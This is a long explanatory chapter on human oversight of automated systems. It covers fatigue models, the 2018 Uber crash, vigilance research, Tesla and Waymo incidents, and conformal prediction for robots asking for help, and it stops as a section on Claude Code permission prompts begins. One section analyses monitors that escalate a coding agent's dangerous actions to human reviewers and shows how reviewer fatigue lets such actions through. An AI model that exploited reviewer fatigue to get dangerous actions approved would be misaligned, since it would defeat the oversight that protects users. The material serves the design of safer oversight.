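FALCON uses a Markov decision process whose state contains the current image and the number of cases the expert has handled. The designers set limits on the share of cases sent to the expert, and the program learns by trial and error which cases to defer to the expert within those limits.

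The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In sessions of 200 photographs, accuracy starts between 70% and 90%, peaks after 5 to 20 deferred photographs and falls to between 40% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues vary these figures at random during training so that the method doesn't need a separate curve for each new expert.

They compared FALCON with four other methods under three patterns of fatigue. The figures below give each method's accuracy after training on the pattern in question, averaged over all ways of dividing the work.

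| Expert's fatigue | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Tracking fatigue helps little with an expert who hardly tires and considerably more with one who tires quickly. But the test builds in the kind of fatigue that FALCON tracks, so FALCON should have some advantage.

The study's closest link to human data is a curve from earlier research on radiologists reading mammograms. Over 100 consecutive readings, their rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66%, so misses rose from 22% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues applied this curve to a simulated expert tested on images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. In the model, every case is equally tiring and the expert does not recover within a session.

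### When more escalation lets more danger through

FALCON chooses which cases to defer within a budget, but someone has to set that budget. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates the choice of budget for AI agents. He hand-labelled 125 actions a coding agent might propose and counted 83 as dangerous, meaning that they should at least need approval. A monitor gives each action a risk score, partly using a language model, and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The rest run automatically.

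The reviewer's reliability after ℓ escalations is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per request. It is 60% at request 45 and reaches its minimum of 20% at request 65.

The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through, either because the monitor didn't escalate them or because the reviewer approved them.

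| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, the least danger gets through when the monitor escalates only some of the actions. Even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, while automatic approval catches none, so escalating an action does harm only by making later reviews less reliable. Escalating a harmless request before 20 dangerous ones, while reliability is falling, adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 expected misses.

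The curve follows from the assumed fatigue function, as Turan says. If r were constant, escalating more actions could never let more danger through. Even without the dataset, averaging 1 − r(ℓ) over 125 requests gives 61%, 52% and 36% for the three capacities under full escalation, not far from the figures in the table.

The best escalation rates are also specific to this dataset. Two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, so a monitor has to escalate often. An agent doing ordinary office work would presumably propose far fewer dangerous actions, so the best rate would probably be much lower. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, which is optimistic.

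Turan lists a human study to measure r(ℓ) as future work. The study would have to plant dangerous requests at random points in a session, so that late requests are no harder than early ones. It would have to vary the number of requests separately from the time spent working, because 50 requests in an hour may tire people differently from 50 in a day. It should also test the effect of breaks, record how often tired reviewers stop harmless actions, and estimate a curve for each person as well as the average.

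To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the study would need about 200 planted dangerous requests early in the sessions and 200 late. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, as might be realistic, that means 40,000 requests in total. The section on permission prompts in Claude Code covers what researchers have measured so far.

### How the operator model can be wrong

Small errors in the operator model can change p considerably. If the operator in the three-task example tires after one task instead of two, the plan's probability of success falls from 69% to 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.63 = 48%. If the operator does tire after two tasks but the designers assume that he never tires, they will choose to ask three times and promise 73%, when the true figure is 51%. The calculation is correct in both cases, so checking it does not reveal the error in the model.

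Better measurements would help, but it isn't always clear what to measure. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) report that workload, vigilance and boredom are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Different measures of workload often disagree, and the same task may burden one operator more than another. They also cite evidence that people can perform worse when they have too little to do. In the drone model, low workload is never worse than high workload, so its formula may have the wrong form as well as the wrong numbers.

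An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of the operators are right 98% of the time when fresh and the other half 82%. The average is still 90%, and the best plan still succeeds in about 69% of missions overall, but the success rate is 82% with the better operators and 57% with the others. A guarantee of 68% therefore holds for the fleet as a whole but not for half of its operators.

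Operators also change over time as they learn, recover during breaks and have bad weeks. A model based on training logs describes operators as they were in training, when they knew someone was watching. The plan may also change them, since operators who receive few requests from the drone get less practice.

One response is to give ranges instead of exact values and calculate p for the worst case. If the fresh operator's accuracy in the three-task example is at least 85% and fatigue begins after two tasks, the plan succeeds with a probability of at least 0.85³, or about 61%. If fatigue might begin after one task and multiply accuracy by as little as 0.6, the guarantee drops to about 37%.

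Feng and colleagues also treat the operator's choice of roads as an opponent's moves in a game, as the car algorithm does with the traffic. On the mission to all six waypoints, such an operator could send the drone around the same three waypoints forever. They therefore assume that the operator leaves some of these choices to the drone, with a probability that designers could estimate from past missions. If the operator never does so, even the shorter mission to waypoints 1, 2 and 6 has a worst-case expected time of about 3,500 time units, far more than when the operator's choices follow known probabilities. Designers who know more about the operator can restrict the range of behaviour in the model and get a better guarantee, but it holds only while the operator stays within that range.

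A monitor can check the claimed p during use, but only over many missions. If the claimed p is 69% and the true rate is 51%, about 100 missions will normally be enough to detect the difference. Supporting a claim of 99.99% would take about 30,000 missions without a failure, and the operators may well have changed by then.

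## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash, 2018

Unlike the drone operator in the previous section, who tires with every task, the safety driver of an automated test car has very few tasks but must keep watching in case the software fails. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90. The safety driver, alone in the car, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

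### The last six seconds

The timeline below follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | – | – | The operator looks down |
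| 5.6 | vehicle | none | Radar detects the pedestrian |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two paths above | |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
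| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | The system detects an emergency and holds back its brakes |
| about 1 | | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as staying in lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions, as if the four-state monitor in the opening section returned to Idle each time somebody relabelled an event. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, a later version that fixed both problems braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

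### An emergency left to the operator

Uber designed the system to do nothing for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or applying the brakes very abruptly. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. It expected the operator to deal with real hazards, but the system sounded no alert when the one-second delay began.

After that second, the system braked hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m, so the collision counted as unavoidable. The road surface allowed braking at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped the car in about 21 m. Immediate full braking might not quite have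 prevented the collision, because brakes take a moment to act, but it would have made the impact much slower.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation favoured Volvo's system because the manufacturer ran it and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

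The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the section on car controllers. The operator therefore had to notice the danger unprompted, the case represented by u in the combined miss rate from the opening section. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, so she did respond to a usable warning, though one case proves little.

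### The board's findings on the operator and Uber

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. This operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before impact, but its data showed no interaction.

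The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The 2-second figure looks cautious. The car was 74 m from the point of impact when the road straightened, and full braking from 45 mph takes about 22 m, so an operator would have had roughly 2.6 seconds before braking had to begin. In a night-time test, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m). But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence about the lighting than about what a driver at normal speed would notice.

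The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

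Uber's cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. These checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, so the count doesn't measure how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

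Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, which let it run more cars. The board found that this increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up, although watching the road wasn't their main job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

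### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights missed more and more signs of submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred steps.

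The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message urging people to try harder also sharply improved it, but telling them in advance to expect more signals in a "danger zone" had no effect.

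Other laboratories have replicated the decline many times. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes three early experiments in which detection rates started between 67% and 85% and fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points. At least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to work that the National Academies cite.

The Uber operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes, long enough for her vigilance to decline. But Mackworth's participants missed skips while trying to watch the dial, whereas she was looking away from the road. His experiment is therefore better evidence about what Uber could have expected from a conscientious operator than about what happened that night.

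### Rare targets and the observer's threshold

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory explains this as a change in how much evidence an observer requires. Suppose the evidence from a harmless scene varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence from a dangerous scene varies around d′ with the same spread. The observer reports a danger when the evidence exceeds a threshold θ. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of scene apart. The table shows the effect of raising θ when d′ is 2.5.

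| Threshold θ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.10 | 34% | 2% |
| 2.81 | 62% | 0.2% |

If p is the share of dangerous scenes, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

θ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.25 when half the scenes are dangerous and 2.81 when only 2% are. An observer trying to minimize errors should therefore miss most of the rare dangers, which is a bad policy when a miss can kill someone. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 2% is 1.25 again. Real observers often end up near the middle row, since miss rates in many studies rise from about 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets are rare.

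*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by a large 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which rarity increased misses only when people got this feedback. Safety drivers get a form of feedback all the time, because they see on each uneventful mile that there was nothing to worry about.

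Some researchers dispute that a higher threshold is the full explanation. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to answering "no" quickly and often knew they had made a mistake. That explanation hardly applies to a driver who never saw the pedestrian. A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms, but in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rarity increased misses without reducing false alarms. False alarms were already infrequent, however, so they had little room to fall. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, possibly because the task was easy.

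Very rare targets seem to be the hardest to spot. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 27% of targets that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Searching in pairs did not improve detection, which suggests that a second person in the Uber car might not have noticed many more hazards, but their presence could still have discouraged the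 driver from watching television.

Researchers also disagree about whether a higher threshold explains the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed a loss of sensitivity over time. Critics replied in 2016 that people in many of these tasks make almost no false alarms, so a higher threshold can reduce only correct detections, which looks like lower sensitivity. More recent work adds another possible explanation, lapses in which the person isn't attending at all. When researchers reanalysed one large study to allow for lapses, the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared. If lapses are the main problem for safety drivers, breaks and alerts should help more than a clearer view of the road.

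### Complacency and automation bias

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the insufficient monitoring of a system that rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

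Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice or training. Uber's three-week training, which included dummies moving into the road, was therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Giving control back to the person from time to time does help, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

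Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the wrong instrument. They proposed comparing how often the person checks with how often they should. The Uber operator checked the road far less often than she should have. But she was distracted by a television show she had chosen to stream, so calling her complacent may make a deliberate breach of the rules sound involuntary.

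Automation bias is the closely related problem of people accepting an automatic system's output without checking it enough. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automatic aid that flagged events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those with the aid responded to only 59% of the same events when it did not flag them. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

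This result shows why designers should measure u after they install the monitor, not before. If a monitor misses 10% of dangerous cases and people catch 97% of those, 0.3% of dangerous cases get through unnoticed. If people catch only 59% because the monitor is there, 4.1% get through, almost 14 times as many.

### How a car checks whether the driver is paying attention

A driver-monitoring system checks on the human verifier. The older method measures torque, the small turning force that hands normally exert on a steering wheel. If the sensor detects no torque for a set time, the car issues a warning. The sensor can miss a relaxed hand resting on the wheel, and it can mistake a weight for a hand. In 2021, engineers at Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to make a Tesla drive on a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. The sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking.

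Newer systems point an infrared camera at the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointed and how far the eyelids are closed, and warns a driver who looks away for too long. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

EU rules for new car models require a warning after a driver looks down for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. The Uber operator's last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, so this warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been too late to avoid the collision. An earlier warning would probably have mattered more. Her 26.5-second glance down 23 minutes before the crash would have triggered one, and a supervisor could have intervened.

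A camera cannot detect that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. Vigilance also declines in listening tasks, which don't require people to look at anything, so attention can fail without any change in gaze. Lowering the time limit for looking away to one second would still miss this kind of lapse, and it would produce more false alarms, for example when a driver checks a mirror.

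### Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise constantly. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of cars using Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Before the Williston crash, which killed the driver, Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. In 2017, the board asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

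In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars after the road-safety agency NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver could be insufficient. A software update made the warnings more prominent and frequent. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something head-on although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At least 13 crashes in the investigation were fatal. The agency immediately opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed and drivers could reverse some of the changes.

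These figures show that the failure in Tempe also occurs among ordinary owners, who have no employer to supervise them. They don't give a miss rate for drivers, because nobody counted the dangers that drivers noticed in time.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Driver monitoring is of limited use against such errors if they happen quickly, because even an attentive driver may see that the car is running a light only once it enters the junction.

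In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial-automation systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The ratings cover how the systems monitor and warn drivers, not how often they crash.

The institute also followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The drivers usually ended a warning within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which they could do without looking at the road.

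## The Waymo remote assistant and the school bus, 2026

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention a camera could monitor. The software in a Waymo car can send questions about a scene to a remote assistant, who works in an operations centre and gives information or advice but does not drive. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

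### The answer "No"

This account follows the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right lane of an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

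The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

These findings are preliminary and do not include a probable cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or later.

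### A recall before the incident and more violations after it

Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles a month earlier because of how they behaved around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. The fault appeared with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Waymo knew of 12 related citations. Its update, which reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November, stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

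Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. More incidents followed on 14 January and 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the March one to its investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service at pick-up and drop-off times.

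In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. This doesn't show that the update had no effect, since the period after it is much longer than the roughly two months the fault had been on the road before it. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. The counts are also incomplete. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car.

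The update probably couldn't have prevented the January incident if the car accepted the assistant's answer. A rule that requires the car to stay still for a bus with active signals has no effect once the software records the signals as inactive.

### A human answer as an unverified input

The property to check is that the car never passes a school bus while the bus's signals are active. Checking this requires knowing whether the signals are active now. If the software can't determine this, the automatic check returns "unknown". The remote assistant then has the same job as the compliance officer in the opening section, giving a reply that the monitor accepts but can't verify. In Austin, the car was in a safe state when it sent its query, and the assistant's reply moved it out of that state.

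Unlike Uber's safety driver in Tempe, the Austin assistant received a specific question and responded to it, so a system that checks for inattention might have found nothing wrong. In the combined miss rate, the assistant's error therefore lowers h, the rate of effective response to alerts, and not u.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Waymo replied that its assistants don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to an available assistant with the right certification, who returns to the pool afterward. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and resolves most requests before anyone answers. Waymo's cars also send requests in ambiguous situations where they could proceed confidently, so the Austin prompt doesn't show how uncertain the software was.

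Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. The average time from request to answer, including the assistant's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo measures assistants on correctness and on handling time, which could encourage quick answers at the expense of careful ones.

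Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants step in. In its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office also criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants without US driving licences, and asks whether network delay or a missing licence contributed to the Austin error. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was still showing its stop arms when the car passed, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter.

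All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The claim is more plausible when an assistant suggests a path, because the car can check the path for obstacles with its own sensors. If the car can't tell whether a bus's signals are active and asks the assistant, it has no equally good way to check the reply.

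### What the public doesn't know about the assistant

NTSB and Waymo have not published several facts that would help to explain the answer:

- The view: whether the assistant saw live video or still images, from which cameras, and whether the stop arms were visible. A still image could catch flashing lights at a moment when they are dark.
- The time: how long the assistant took, and whether a target for handling time applied.
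- The training: whether the assistant had practised on school buses and knew the Texas rule, and whether "active signals" clearly included the stop arms.
- The choices: whether the assistant could reply "cannot tell", and how often "No" is the right answer to this prompt. An assistant who almost always sees harmless buses may come to expect them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo about some of this in December, before the Austin incident. It asked for the criteria by which a car or an assistant decides to proceed past a stopped bus, video of any assistance, and an explanation of how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

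### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is of little use, and one that trusts a language model's stated confidence may ask too rarely. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, choose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

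1. A language model lists possible next actions, adds the option "not listed here" and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, the designers collect N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
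4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose that in nine examples, the model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. Each example's score is 1 minus that confidence. With ε = 0.2, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.45. If the model gives "signals active" 0.70 and "signals off" 0.25, the robot keeps only the first and acts on it. With ε = 0.1, the cutoff is the ninth-smallest score and the confidence threshold drops to 0.20, so the robot keeps both options and asks.

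*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this works. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine is therefore at least 8/10, even if the model's confidence scores are poor. Poor scores only make the robot ask more often. A low error rate requires many examples, since for ε = 0.01 the cutoff exists only with at least 99.

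In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62%. A simpler method that adds up the model's confidence scores needed help in 81% of trials to match KnowNo. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, so such a guarantee can require a lot of human work.

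The guarantee is an average over all scenarios. If one scenario in 1,000 involves a school bus, a robot that is right 99% of the time overall could still be wrong at every bus. The guarantee also no longer holds if the scenarios change, for example when a software update alters the scores.

Later work changes what designers calibrate. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to use patterns of uncertainty to recognise when a robot needs help, and finds conformal prediction useful as a baseline but not well suited to long sequences of actions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and counting failures, because a little uncertainty early in a task can affect everything that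 follows.

### When the person is wrong

Ren and colleagues prove their guarantee "under the assumption of accurate human help", meaning that the person must choose the correct option if it is in the set and stop the robot if it is not. They name human error as a limitation and leave it to future work.

A simple bound shows what the assumption is worth. If the robot asks in a share r of scenarios and the person answers those questions correctly with probability a, then

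failure rate ≤ ε + r(1 − a).

With the kitchen figures and a person who is right 95% of the time, the bound rises from 15% to 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 18%. If the designers reduce ε to 1% and the robot therefore asks in 90% of scenarios, the bound is 5.5%, and human error accounts for 4.5 points of it. Reducing ε further would help little, and could do harm if the extra questions tired the person.

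Better calibration of this kind would probably not have helped in Austin, because the car did send a query to the remote assistant. The designers also need a rule for how much the car should rely on the assistant's answer.

### Making a wrong answer less dangerous

After the assistant answers "No", the car could keep checking its cameras for a stop arm as it approaches, and stop again if it recognises one. This would also cover an answer that was correct when the assistant gave it but became false two seconds later, when the bus driver switched on the signals. Waymo says its cars continue to validate suggestions while they drive, but it's not public whether this included the bus's signals. The car has to stop before it draws level with the bus, because stopping beside children who are crossing may be no safer than continuing.

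Designers can also require stronger evidence for leaving a safe state than for staying in it. Suppose the car estimates a 60% probability that the signals are active, and assistants are wrong 5% of the time whichever answer is correct. After a "No", Bayes' theorem gives

P(active given "No") = 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 7%.

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when this probability is below about 1%, so a single "No" isn't enough. If the car's own estimate had been 10%, a "No" would have lowered it to 0.6%, which is enough to go. The software should therefore combine the answer with its own estimate instead of replacing the estimate. It could also ask a second assistant (the section on the EU AI Act covers second human checkers), but two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake.

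A third change is to let the assistant reply "cannot tell". An assistant who must choose between yes and no will guess when a lorry hides the stop arm, and the car can't distinguish a guess from knowledge. The car should stay where it is if the assistant replies "cannot tell" or doesn't reply. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, already requires a truck to remain safe if no assistant responds, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

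Designers would have to watch how often assistants use the new option, because someone who always chose it would never be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI models that may answer "cannot be determined". It reports how often a model answers, its accuracy when it does, and its accuracy with refusals counted as errors. The same three figures would work for assistants, although that study used a scripted stand-in instead of a person.

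### The cost in delay

All these precautions make cars wait longer, and a waiting car can block the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

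Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This figure includes ordinary traffic delays as well as waits for a remote assistant. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for assistance and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

A rough calculation shows how requests could exceed the capacity of a pool of assistants. If each answer takes 20 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants can handle 210 requests a minute. If 829 cars each asked once every three minutes, they would send 276 requests a minute. Requiring two answers per request would halve the capacity to 105.

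Waiting for a school bus does much less harm. The law already requires the car to wait while the signals are active, and the wait normally ends when the bus drives away. If the assistant can't tell or doesn't answer, the car can stay where it is until the bus leaves. It would need another rule for a bus that is parked for the day, but that mistake would delay the car, not endanger a child.

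## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The user of an AI coding agent has to answer its requests in the middle of other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day, whereas a remote assistant's whole job is to answer a car's requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the original default, under which the user had to approve every file edit and shell command. The user could approve a command, refuse it, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

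In 2026, Anthropic shifted most of these permission decisions from people to a second language model. It also published figures on how well people had been making them, including a test that compared people with the model on the same dangerous commands.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

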